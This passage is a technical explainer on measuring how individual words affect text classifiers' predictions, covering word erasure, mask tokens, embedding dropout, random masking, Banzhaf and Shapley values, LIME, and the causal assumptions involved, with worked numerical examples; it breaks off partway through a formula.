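# Estimating the causal effect of words and phrases on text classifiers by masking and embedding dropout

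## How text classifiers read words, and what masking and dropout do to them

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews, topics for news stories, or spam and not spam for emails. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations using constants learned from training examples. Nobody can tell from those constants which word pushed a review towards "positive". A direct way to find out is to remove a word, run the network again and compare the two outputs. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) made this a general method for language tasks in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*.

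One can take a word away by deleting it from the text, replacing it with a special symbol, or setting to zero the numbers that represent it inside the network. These methods can give different results, for reasons that a four-word review can illustrate.

### From a review to a probability

In *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015) use the review "Predator is a masterpiece" to explain the deep averaging network, a very simple classifier.

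A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word, but a rare word may take several tokens. BERT, the Google model behind a large family of classifiers, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Removing one word from BERT's input therefore sometimes means removing two or three tokens.

The network then looks up each token's row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network. An embedding has 300 numbers in the deep averaging network and 768 in the smaller version of BERT. The deep averaging network averages the four embeddings and passes the result through a few layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers a layer outputs are its hidden units.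 The last step produces one number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and there are no hidden layers. "Predator" is (0.4, 0.8), "is" and "a" are both (0, 0.2), and "masterpiece" is (3.6, 0.4). The average of the four embeddings is (1.0, 0.4). Let the positive logit be 1.5 times the first coordinate plus 0.5 times the second, and the negative logit −0.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The logits are then 1.7 and −0.3, and the probability of "positive" is 0.88. The table shows the probability after each of three different removals.

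| Change to the input | Average | Positive and negative logits | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.00, 0.40) | 1.70, −0.30 | 0.88 |
| Delete "masterpiece" and average three words | (0.13, 0.40) | 0.40, 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Set the embedding of "masterpiece" to zero and average four | (0.10, 0.30) | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Set the first coordinate to zero in every word | (0.00, 0.40) | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50 |

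An average ignores word order, so the word "entertained" might mislead such a model in the sentence "You'll be more entertained getting hit by a bus", an example from Iyyer and colleagues. BERT keeps the order by adding to each token's embedding a second vector that encodes its position (and a third that tells the first of two texts from the second). The smaller version of BERT passes these sums through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention replaces the vector at every position with a weighted mix of the vectors at all positions, so after one layer the vector for "masterpiece" already contains some information from "Predator". BERT also puts a special classification token at the front of every text and computes the logits from that token's final vector.

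### Where to intervene

An intervention sets some part of this chain to a chosen value and runs the rest of the network from there. The replacement for a removed part is called the reference state. There are four obvious places to intervene.

Deleting a word from the text shifts the words after it one position earlier and may make the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing its token with another keeps everything else in place. One can also set the word's embedding to zero, either the whole vector or a single coordinate. In BERT, zeroing only the token's own embedding leaves the position vector in the sum, so the network still receives the information that there is a token at that position, but not which one. Inside the layers, one can set a hidden unit to zero and recompute only the layers above it.

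A hidden unit comes after the network has mixed information from different words, so setting it to zero may remove some information about several words and may leave most of what the network derived from "masterpiece" intact in other units. Zeroing a unit therefore measures the contribution of an internal feature, which need not correspond to any one word.

### The mask token

BERT and its relatives have a ready-made stand-in for a missing word, a special symbol called the mask token, which comes from the way Devlin and colleagues trained BERT. They took unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the token positions in each passage at random, and trained the network to predict the original token at each of them from the words on both sides. They put the mask token at 80% of the picked positions and a random token at 10%, and left the original token at the other 10%. The textbook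 *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the masking with a film review, "this movie is great", in which the mask token replaces "great".

Fine-tuning, or training on labelled examples, comes afterwards and does not use the mask token. Devlin and colleagues knew of this mismatch and included the random and unchanged tokens to reduce it. A researcher who wants to remove a word can replace it with the mask token, which holds the word's place and appeared at about 12% of positions in the first round of training. But ordinary fine-tuning does not train the network to label reviews that contain mask tokens.

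Most generative models, such as the GPT series, have no mask token. They are trained to predict the next token from the ones before it, whereas BERT-type encoders use context from both sides (*Beyond Token Limits*, 2025). The token to be predicted always comes at the end of the text, so no symbol has to mark its place. Removing a word from the middle of a prompt therefore requires a reference state other than a mask token.

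Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models are both used to classify text. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. On long IMDB film reviews, the best encoder scored 94.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy, and the best prompted model scored 96.5. On shorter film-review phrases, BERT and Claude tied at 94.4. The encoders cost 12 to 33 US dollars per million IMDB reviews, and the prompted models cost 843 to 2,120. The ranking depends on the task and the language. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models took first place more often than a fine-tuned BERT-like model.

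For measuring the effect of words, access to a model's probabilities matters more than these scores. A fine-tuned encoder exposes its logits and probabilities, as Valdes Gonzalez points out, while commercial interfaces to large language models typically return only a label or a likelihood that can't be compared across providers. A researcher who sees only the label would miss a word whose removal lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.55 without changing the label.

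### Dropout as a way of training

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, which occurs when a large network fits chance patterns in its training examples. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) switched off each hidden unit with probability one half, drawing again each time they presented a training example. Each unit therefore had to learn to be useful without depending on particular other units being active. After training, they switched on every unit and halved the outgoing weights, because twice as many units were active.

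Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) state this in general form in *Dropout*. Let p be the probability of keeping a unit, and y the unit's output. On each training pass, the unit outputs r × y instead of y, where r is a random number that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average of r × y is p × y, so the finished network, with all units on, would produce signals that are too large. Multiplying the weights by p after training corrects this, as does dividing the surviving outputs by p during training. If p is one half, the second method turns an output of 3 into 0 on half the passes and 6 on the other half, which keeps the average at 3.

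A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible thinned versions, all with the same weights, and the finished network approximates the average of their predictions fairly well. On images of handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 random thinned networks to match the finished network.

Iyyer and colleagues applied dropout to words instead of hidden units. On each training pass, their word dropout removes randomly chosen tokens and averages the embeddings of the rest. Dropping 30% of the words worked best on a set of history quiz questions, where it raised accuracy by almost three percentage points. Word dropout sometimes removes the word that decides the label, such as "horrible" in "the crab rangoon was especially horrible", so the network trains on a neutral sentence with a negative label. Iyyer and colleagues still saw improvements throughout, and their explanation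 is that relatively few words predict the label.

Other variants differ in what one random draw removes. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, drop word types, so their method removes either both instances of "the" from "the dog and the cat" or neither. *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification* (2018) describes two forms of dropout. One replaces dropped words with the embedding for "unknown word", and the other drops one embedding coordinate from every word in the text at once. Only the second needs rescaling, since the first keeps the sequence the same length. Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, give each word in the vocabulary its own dropout rate, learned during training, so that words of little use for the task tend to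 disappear.

Embedding dropout can mean zeroing a whole embedding or only some of its coordinates. The intended meaning is not always clear at the start of a paper, so readers have to check.

### Dropout on a finished model

Setting the embedding of "horrible" to zero is the same operation during training and in a finished classifier, but it has different effects. Training keeps the label "negative" fixed and adjusts the weights to make that label more likely even without "horrible". In a finished classifier, the weights stay fixed, and researchers measure how much the output changes when they drop the word.

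The two uses also interfere with each other. Gal and Ghahramani say word dropout is meant to encourage a model not to "depend" on single words. If it succeeds, removing one word from the trained model's input should change the output less than it otherwise would. A small effect can therefore reflect how the model was trained as much as the word itself.

Networks vary widely in how much dropout they were trained with, and so in how often they have processed zeroed values before a researcher zeroes any. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace how the usual dropout rate fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT and GPT-2, with no reported dropout in more recent open models such as LLaMA. In their own experiments, models trained without dropout on a single pass through the data did better on every capability they measured. Liu et al. kept dropout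 for fine-tuning, which repeats the same examples.

Monte Carlo dropout applies dropout to finished models for a purpose unrelated to the effects of words. Gal and Ghahramani keep setting units to zero at random at prediction time, run the network many times and average the predictions. On a standard test of predicting the next word, averaging 1,000 passes lowered the perplexity of their best large model, a measure of how poorly it predicts, from 75.2 to 73.4. The average doesn't preserve which units were off on each pass. Estimating effects with random token dropout requires a record of which words were masked on each pass, because it compares the passes in which a word such as "masterpiece" was present with those in which it was absent.

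### Intervention, correlation and attention

The causal question is what the classifier would have output if this word were missing and the rest of the text were unchanged. Counting how often the word appears with each predicted label can't answer this. Suppose the classifier labels 80% of reviews containing "cinematography" as positive. If those reviews also tend to contain "beautiful" and "stunning", and the classifier responds only to those words, deleting "cinematography" would change nothing despite the correlation.

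*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) uses the term confounder for a third factor that influences both of the things being compared. In one of its examples, a classifier trained to find diagnoses in notes from several hospitals learns to put weight on formatting marks, because hospitals differ both in their writing style and in how often they see the disease. The formatting is only correlated with the disease in the training data, but it affects the model's output, so changing it may change the prediction even when the patient's condition is the same. Removing words from a classifier's input measures their effect on the model's output, not their effect in the world.

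A word can also change a sentence's meaning for a human reader without changing the label a classifier gives it. In the slides for their talk, Iyyer and colleagues list the predictions of two sentiment models for "the movie was bad" and "the movie was not bad". Both models labelled both sentences negative, even though "not" reverses the verdict for a human reader. Adding "not" may still have shifted the models' probabilities.

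Attention weights can be read after a single run without removing any words, but finding out whether a word changes the output requires changing the input. Li and colleagues accept attention as an important means of explanation, at least for tasks like translation, in which parts of the output line up with parts of the input. But an attention weight gives the share of one position's vector in the mix at another position, in one layer. The smaller BERT computes 144 sets of these weights, 12 in each of 12 layers. A vector with a large share may contain nothing that later layers use, and a word with a small share in one set may reach the output through another.

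In statistics, the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without a treatment, and the treatment's effect is the difference between them. Judea Pearl's do-notation distinguishes an intervention from a correlation. P(positive | word absent) is the probability of "positive" among reviews that happen to lack the word, while P(positive | do(word absent)) is the probability of "positive" after someone removes the word.

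In medicine, one can never see how the same patient would fare both with and without a treatment at the same time, which Feder and colleagues cite as the fundamental problem of causal inference. A classifier with its training dropout switched off always gives the same output for the same input, so one can run it on the review with "masterpiece", run it again with that word's embedding set to zero, and subtract the second output from the first. In the invented example, the difference is 0.88 − 0.55 = 0.33.

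## What the causal effect of a word on a prediction is

The effect of 0.33 for "masterpiece" holds for one four-word review. In another review, the word could have a smaller or even opposite effect, because a classifier's response to a word depends on the words around it. Anyone who reports a word's effect therefore has to specify the contexts they measured it in and, if there were several, how they averaged the results.

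Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these invented probabilities for the phrase "not good", where masking a word means putting it in whatever reference state the researcher has chosen.

| Words the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither (both masked) | 0.50 |
| "good" only | 0.90 |
| "not" only | 0.40 |
| "not good" | 0.15 |

### One text, a corpus and random maskings

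The word effect is the classifier's output with a word present minus its output with the word masked, with the rest of the text unchanged. In the phrase "not good", the effect of "good" is 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25. Without "not", the effect is 0.90 − 0.50 = +0.40. The classifier treats "not" alone as weak evidence of a bad review and "not good" as strong evidence, so "good" makes the phrase more negative.

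Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, define the same quantity in do-notation, for features that are either present (1) or absent (0):

effect of Xᵢ = P(y | do(Xᵢ = 1), do(X′ = x′)) − P(y | do(Xᵢ = 0), do(X′ = x′))

Here X′ stands for all the other features and x′ for the values the experimenter holds them at. Li, Tran and colleagues estimate the effect from a table of inputs and the model's predictions. This requires extra assumptions, such as that the table includes every common cause of its variables. A researcher who can run the classifier on altered texts can measure the effect directly.

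The average effect of a word depends on which contexts it is averaged over. One choice is all the texts in a corpus that contain the word. If 10% of the reviews with "good" say "not good", and no other words make a difference, the average effect of "good" is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × (−0.25) = +0.335. Another choice is a single text with its other words masked at random. If "not" is masked half the time, the average effect of "good" is +0.075. The effect of "not" is −0.75 with "good" and −0.10 without it, so its average effect is −0.425 if "good" is masked half the time.

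So "good" has an effect of −0.25, +0.335 or +0.075 on the same classifier. All three are weighted averages of −0.25 and +0.40 that differ only in the weight on the context containing "not".

The figure of −0.25 explains why this review scored so low, which is what a person disputing a decision about one text would want to know. The corpus average describes the word's usual effect, and it would fall in a corpus with more negation. The average over random maskings measures the word's effect on this review's score when any of the other words might be missing. It can detect influence that other words hide in the full text, but many maskings of a long review are fragments that nobody would write.

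Li, Tran and colleagues define an average that differs slightly from the corpus average above. They weight each context by how common it is in the data, whether or not the feature occurs there. For words, this average would include the effect of inserting "good" into texts that lack it.

### Random token dropout as an experiment

Testing every masking of a two-word phrase takes four runs of the classifier, but a 20-word text has more than a million possible maskings (2²⁰), so researchers have to sample them. Random token dropout masks each word independently with a fixed probability, here one half. The estimated effect of "good" is the classifier's mean output over the runs that kept the word minus its mean output over the runs that masked it.

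This is a randomised experiment, like a drug trial in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Because each word has its own coin toss, "not" turns up about equally often in the runs with "good" and the runs without it. Only chance can upset the balance, and the standard error measures how far off the estimate is likely to be as a result:

estimate = Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀, standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

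Ȳ₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the outputs in the n₁ runs with the word, and Ȳ₀, s₀ and n₀ are the corresponding values for the runs without it.

In the runs with "good", the output is either 0.90 or 0.15, so the mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.375. In the runs without it, the output is either 0.50 or 0.40, so the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The difference in means is 0.075, as expected. But with 100 runs, 50 on each side, the standard error is about 0.054, too large to distinguish the effect from zero. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 2,900 runs. The effect of "not" is much easier to detect, because with the same 100 runs, its estimate would be about −0.425, with a standard error of 0.033.

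The main advantage of masking many words at once is that every run counts towards the estimate for every word. The disadvantage is that each word adds noise to the estimates for the others. A linear regression with one indicator per word removes part of this noise. In the example, it lowers the standard error for "good" from 0.054 to about 0.033 with the same 100 runs.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, use the logic of randomised trials to study typos, shuffled words and other noise. Such noise tends to occur together with other features of a text, so they randomly gave each text one of two labels, then added noise only to the texts with one of those labels. The noise was the only systematic difference between the two groups, so a model trained on these labels could do better than chance only by detecting it.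 The models that detected a type of noise most easily also tended to lose the most accuracy when it appeared in ordinary test texts.

The average effect also depends on the masking probability. If the program keeps "not" with probability q, the average effect of "good" is 0.40 − 0.65q, which is positive when q is below about 0.62 and negative when it is above. Masking 15% of the words (q = 0.85) would give an effect of about −0.15, while masking half of them (q = 0.5) would give +0.075.

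### Banzhaf and Shapley values

Game theorists worked out averages like these long before anyone applied them to classifiers. A cooperative game assigns a value to every set of players, such as the profit a group of employees would make together, and the theory proposes ways to divide the credit among the players. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, treat a model's features as the players and its output as the value. They show that many methods that explain models by removing features correspond to known ways of dividing credit.

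The Banzhaf value of word i in a text of d words is

ψᵢ = (1/2ᵈ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other words, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. Every set has the same weight. Independent masking with probability one half makes every set equally likely, so the difference in means from random token dropout is an estimate of the Banzhaf value.

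RISE, a method for images, also masks features with probability one half, but as Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out, it uses only the runs in which the feature was present. It would give "good" a score of 0.525 and "not" 0.275. Banzhaf values give the same ranking, but here the score for "not" is positive even though the word lowers the output.

Other masking probabilities lead to other values. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended a game from whole players to fractions between 0 and 1, which one can read as each player's probability of taking part. The extended function gives the expected value of the game. For "not good", with g and n as the probabilities of keeping "good" and "not", it is

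f(g, n) = 0.50 + 0.40g − 0.10n − 0.65gn

The slope of this function with respect to g is 0.40 − 0.65n, which is the average effect of "good" when the program keeps "not" with probability n. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that the Banzhaf value is the slope when every probability is one half.

The Shapley value is the average of the slope over all keeping probabilities from 0 to 1:

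φᵢ = ∫₀¹ eᵢ(q) dq

Here eᵢ(q) is the average effect of word i when each other word stays with probability q. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives it as Σ q^|S| (1 − q)^(d−1−|S|) [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where |S| is the number of words in S.

With two words, the slope is linear in q, so its average (the Shapley value) equals its value at the midpoint (the Banzhaf value). With three words, the two values can differ. Suppose a review contains three words of praise, and any one of them is enough to raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Each word adds 0.4 if the other two are absent and nothing otherwise, so eᵢ(q) = 0.4(1 − q)². The Banzhaf value of each word is 0.10 and the Shapley value is 0.133.

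Shapley values always add up to the difference in prediction between the full text and the fully masked one. For the three words of praise, they add up to 0.4. In the phrase "not good" they are +0.075 and −0.425, which add up to 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.35. Banzhaf values need not add up to this difference, but if two players merge into one, the new player's Banzhaf value is the sum of the old ones. This suits tokenized text, because a word split into two tokens gets the same value whether a researcher masks the tokens together or masks them separately and adds up the results. Shapley values do not guarantee this. If two of the three words of praise merge, their joint Shapley value is 0.20, although their separate values add up to 0.27.

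Random masking can give a biased estimate of a Shapley value if a program draws a new masking probability for each run, pools all the runs and compares those with and without "good". Runs with a low masking probability tend to contain both "good" and "not", so the two words occur together more often than they would by chance, and "not" becomes a confounder. In the example, the pooled difference is −0.07, while the Shapley value is +0.075.

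Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, avoid this by switching each feature on and off within the same random mask, which takes up to one extra model run per feature for each mask. In their experiments on small neural networks, the estimates varied less than those of an earlier sampling algorithm. Pairing each mask with one that swaps the present and absent features reduced the variance further.

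### Fitting a linear model to masked texts

LIME, one of the most popular explanation methods, scores words by fitting a regression to a classifier's outputs on masked texts. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) describe the standard program in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. For a text of d distinct words, the program draws a number s between 1 and d, deletes every occurrence of s randomly chosen words, and runs the classifier. It does this 5,000 times by default, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. The model's coefficients are the scores. LIME can also replace each removed word with the token for "unknown word", as in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which analyzes LIME on an attention-based classifier.

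The fit counts lightly masked texts more heavily. Each text has the weight

exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

where ν is a setting called the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. A text that has lost a quarter of its words has a weight of 0.87, one that has lost half of them 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters 0.14. LIME scores therefore lean towards contexts close to the full text.

The sign of a score can depend on the bandwidth, just as the sign for "good" depended on the masking probability. In one review that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

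They also tested LIME on classifiers simple enough for the right answer to be obvious. One rule labelled a review 1 if it contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave high scores to those three words and near-zero scores to the rest. Their mathematical guarantee requires a number of samples that includes the factor exp(10/ν²), which is more than 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth. In practice, 5,000 samples were enough to match their predictions closely.

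Regression can also produce the game-theoretic values. If all 2ᵈ maskings have equal weight, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values. Hammer and Holzman showed this in 1992 for games with yes-or-no outcomes in which an extra player never does harm. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves it for all games and estimates the values from a small sample of maskings. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) covers the regression for Shapley values, which weights the maskings differently and must exactly reproduce the outputs for the full text and the fully masked text.

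For "not good", the equal-weight fit starts from 0.6625, adds 0.075 if "good" is present, and subtracts 0.425 if "not" is present. It is off by 0.16 on all four probabilities in the table. The Shapley fit has the same two coefficients but starts from 0.50, so it is exact for "not good" but predicts 0.575 for "good" alone, where the classifier gives 0.90. No linear fit can match all four probabilities, because the effects of the two words don't add up to their joint effect.

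Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply this kind of regression to language models that answer questions about a supplied text or summarise it. Their method removes each sentence of the text with probability one half and computes how probable the model's original answer is without the removed sentences. In one example, they used 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 observations, so they use LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero. This works when only a few sentences matter for a given statement in the answer, which they found to be common.

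The ContextCite paper tested its scores on two language models and three datasets by removing the highest-scoring sentences, and by predicting the results of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. But LASSO shrinks coefficients towards zero, so a zero may mean the effect was too small to detect with so few runs.

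### Probabilities or log-odds

All the effects so far are differences in probability. Effects can also be measured in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For a classifier with two labels, the log-odds equal one logit minus the other. Zeroing the embedding of "masterpiece" lowered the log-odds from 2.0 to 0.2.

The scale can change which of two words appears more important. The table compares two falls in probability, using natural logarithms.

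| Fall in probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.65 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is the smaller of the two in probability but about four times as large in log-odds. It multiplies the probability of the other label by five, from 0.01 to 0.05.

The sign of a word's average effect can depend on whether the effect is measured in probability or log-odds. Suppose a word raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.55 in one text and lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 in another. Its average effect is +0.03 in probability and −0.62 in log-odds.

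Probability is suited to measuring a word's practical consequences. If a filter deletes every message that scores above 0.5, a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 saves a message, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 doesn't. Log-odds are better for measuring how strongly a word counts as evidence in the model, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. If two words each add 2 to the log-odds, the first might raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and the second would then raise it only from 0.88 to 0.98. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues chose log-odds for the related reason that a linear model can predict any number, while probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1.

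Other researchers use the logarithm of the probability. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a token in a prompt by dividing the probability of the model's response given the whole prompt by its probability when the value of that token is unknown, then taking the log. A score of 0.69 means that the token doubles the probability of the response. With a two-label classifier, the result on this scale depends on which label is scored. The fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is a change of 0.04 for the first label and 1.61 for the second, whereas in log-odds it is 1.65 for both.

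Covert, Lundberg and Lee list another option, the model's loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the true label. A word's effect on the loss shows whether it makes the prediction more accurate. If the true label of "not good" is negative, "good" reduces the loss, since it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.40 to 0.15.

### The cost of running the model again

Removing each word in turn takes one run per word plus one for the intact text, so a 200-word review takes 201 runs. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez reported for film reviews, this would cost less than a cent per review with a fine-tuned encoder and about 17 to 43 cents with a prompted model. Shilpika and colleagues' method is even harder to run in full because its formula for a single position sums over every token in the vocabulary.

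Gradients can approximate the effect of removing a word with less computation. One backward pass measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each embedding. Removing a word is a larger change, so a method called integrated gradients adds up the gradients at many points between a reference input and the real one. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares these scores with measured removal effects in two open language models. In ten randomly chosen examples, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens have scores near zero, where noise dominates.

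Attention weights take no extra computation to obtain, but averaging them over all attention heads gives unreliable scores. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduce AT2, which multiplies the attention a token receives from each head by a learned coefficient and sums the results to score the token. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 training examples, hid random halves of the tokens from the model 32 times per example, and chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the resulting changes in log-odds.

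This training takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run, if the model has already processed the text. After about 2,000 texts, AT2 has used less compute in total than a method that needs 32 runs per text. On summaries, question answering and a model's intermediate reasoning, it did about as well as regressions fitted separately to each example using many removals. Weights learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as weights learned from the task itself.

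AT2 scores predict removal effects, but not in units of probability or log-odds. Training maximises the correlation between predicted and actual changes, and doubling every score leaves that correlation the same. The scores can therefore rank the words of a text, but they do not give the size of any word's effect.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates what a model would output if any single token were removed, without running the model separately for each removal. It treats removal as a mask on the attention weights, which gives the same result as deleting the token and leaving the others at their original positions. One theorem, adapted from earlier work on training data, bounds the largest error over all the tokens at once. The computation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens and with 1/ε², where ε is the error tolerance, so halving the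 tolerance quadruples the computation. The bound also contains a constant for the network's numerical stability, and the guarantee is weak if that constant is large.

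## The assumptions behind a causal reading

In their summary of methods that mask words or drop parts of an embedding, Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, note that researchers usually define the causal effect as the resulting change in the outcome. People tend to draw a stronger conclusion from this definition. If removing "masterpiece" lowered the probability of "positive", they conclude that "masterpiece" caused the prediction. That inference relies on five assumptions.

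1. The experimenter sets the input, so nothing confounds the comparison.
2. "Absent" names one well-defined condition.
3. Masking one word leaves the other words as they were.
4. Words can vary independently of one another.
5. The model's behaviour on the altered text reveals its ordinary behaviour.

The assumptions near the top of the list are easier to defend than the last. Even if all five hold, they establish only that a word or phrase affects the classifier's output, which need not reflect any causal relationship outside the model.

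### Setting the input removes confounding

The experimenter changes one word and keeps the others the same in both runs, so the other words can't account for the difference in the classifier's output. This holds even for words that tend to appear together, such as "masterpiece", "stunning" and "moved", which a reviewer who liked a film may use in the same review.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) represents each feature with two variables, one for its true value in the world and one for the value fed to the model. Normally the two agree. An intervention changes only the value fed to the model, so computing its effect doesn't require knowing what causes what in the world.

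The choice of what replaces masked words can reintroduce confounding. In an example adapted from Janzing and colleagues, half of all reviews contain both "stunning" and "cinematography", the other half contain neither, and a model outputs 1 if a review contains "stunning" and 0 otherwise. If a program fills each gap with whatever usually accompanies the remaining words, a review reduced to "cinematography" gets "stunning" back, and the model outputs 1. Each word then has a Shapley value of 0.25, although the model's output does not depend on "cinematography". If the program fills gaps without regard to the remaining words, "stunning" gets 0.5 and "cinematography" gets 0.

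Interventions can also reveal which correlations in the data a model uses. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high in pairs with "never" as in other pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this correlation doesn't show that a BERT model trained on MNLI uses the word. They had a language model propose surface patterns, kept those that correlated with a label, and rewrote texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning. They confirmed an effect on BERT for nine of ten patterns, but for only six on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT trained on the same pairs. They confirmed no effects in sentiment classifiers.

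### What "absent" means

A drug trial can compare a drug with a placebo or with no pill, and the two comparisons may give different answers. Statisticians therefore require a treatment to have no hidden versions. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) lists this condition among the assumptions for estimating effects of text. Word removal seems to violate it, since deleting "masterpiece" from the four-word review gave a different probability from zeroing its embedding.

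A claim that a word caused a prediction is incomplete until it names the reference state the word is compared with. Once it does, the effect is well defined. "Masterpiece", for example, has one effect compared with a zero vector and another compared with deletion. How much the choice of reference state matters in real models is an empirical question.

"Present" can be just as vague when researchers average over a corpus. Frees and Pollack studied the word "love" in IMDB film reviews and printed a sample of the passages their program had matched. One reviewer describes a character who "falls in love", another mentions the film *Love Actually*, and a third writes as a "thriller-lover". An average effect of "love" mixes all these uses. The effect in a single review avoids this problem because it concerns one particular occurrence.

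### Do the other words stay the same?

Deletion fails this test in several ways. In the deep averaging network, deleting one of four words raises the weight of each remaining word from a quarter to a third. This is the only reason that deleting "masterpiece" gave a probability of 0.57 while zeroing its embedding gave 0.55. In BERT, deleting a word changes the position vectors of the words after it.

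Deletion can also change the tokens of the remaining words. The tokenizers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa include the space before a word in the word's token. Deleting "Predator" and the space after it from the start of a text leaves "is" without a space before it, so the network looks up a different token with a different embedding. In languages written without spaces, the characters on either side of a deleted word may merge into a new token.

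Researchers can check for both problems. They can compare the token lists before and after the deletion to see whether the remaining tokens changed. To isolate the effect of the shift, they can compare the classifier's output when the gap is closed with its output when the remaining tokens keep their original positions. Replacing each token of a word with a mask avoids the shift, but the number of masks still reveals how many tokens the word had.

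Masking a word changes how the network represents the rest of the text, because attention spreads the effect to the vectors of all the other words. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, base a wider objection on this kind of interdependence. They adopt the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which requires surgical interventions that change one variable while holding the other relevant variables fixed.

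Grimsley and colleagues criticize two experiments on attention weights. In one, researchers scrambled the attention weights of trained networks and often got the same output. In the other, researchers set weights to zero, in some cases more than 90% of them, without changing the result. Both teams concluded that attention weights do not explain predictions. Grimsley and colleagues agree with the conclusion but reject the reasoning. They argue that attention weights depend on the layers below them, so nobody can change the weights surgically, and the experiments can't establish cause and effect. They also claim that the depth of modern language networks prevents any causal explanation based on manipulating the networks' parts.

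That wider claim is too strong for input words. No earlier layer computes the input, so an experimenter can change one word and hold all the others fixed. The vectors that change afterwards lie on the route from the word to the output. The experimenter only needs to hold fixed the causes that reach the output by some other route, and word masking can do this. Grimsley and colleagues seem to want intermediate variables held fixed too, since they present a diagram in which one variable affects another only through others and conclude that no surgical intervention could explain the link. By that standard, nobody could show that a switch turns on a lamp, because the current in the wire also changes. The objection has more force against changes to attention weights or hidden units.

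### Can words vary independently?

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat a network as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a function that computes each one from its causes. In a network, each unit is a function of the units in the layer below, and factors outside the network, such as a reviewer's opinion, determine the inputs. Substituting each layer into the next eliminates the hidden units and leaves one function from the inputs to the output. The average causal effect of setting input xᵢ to the value α is

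ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

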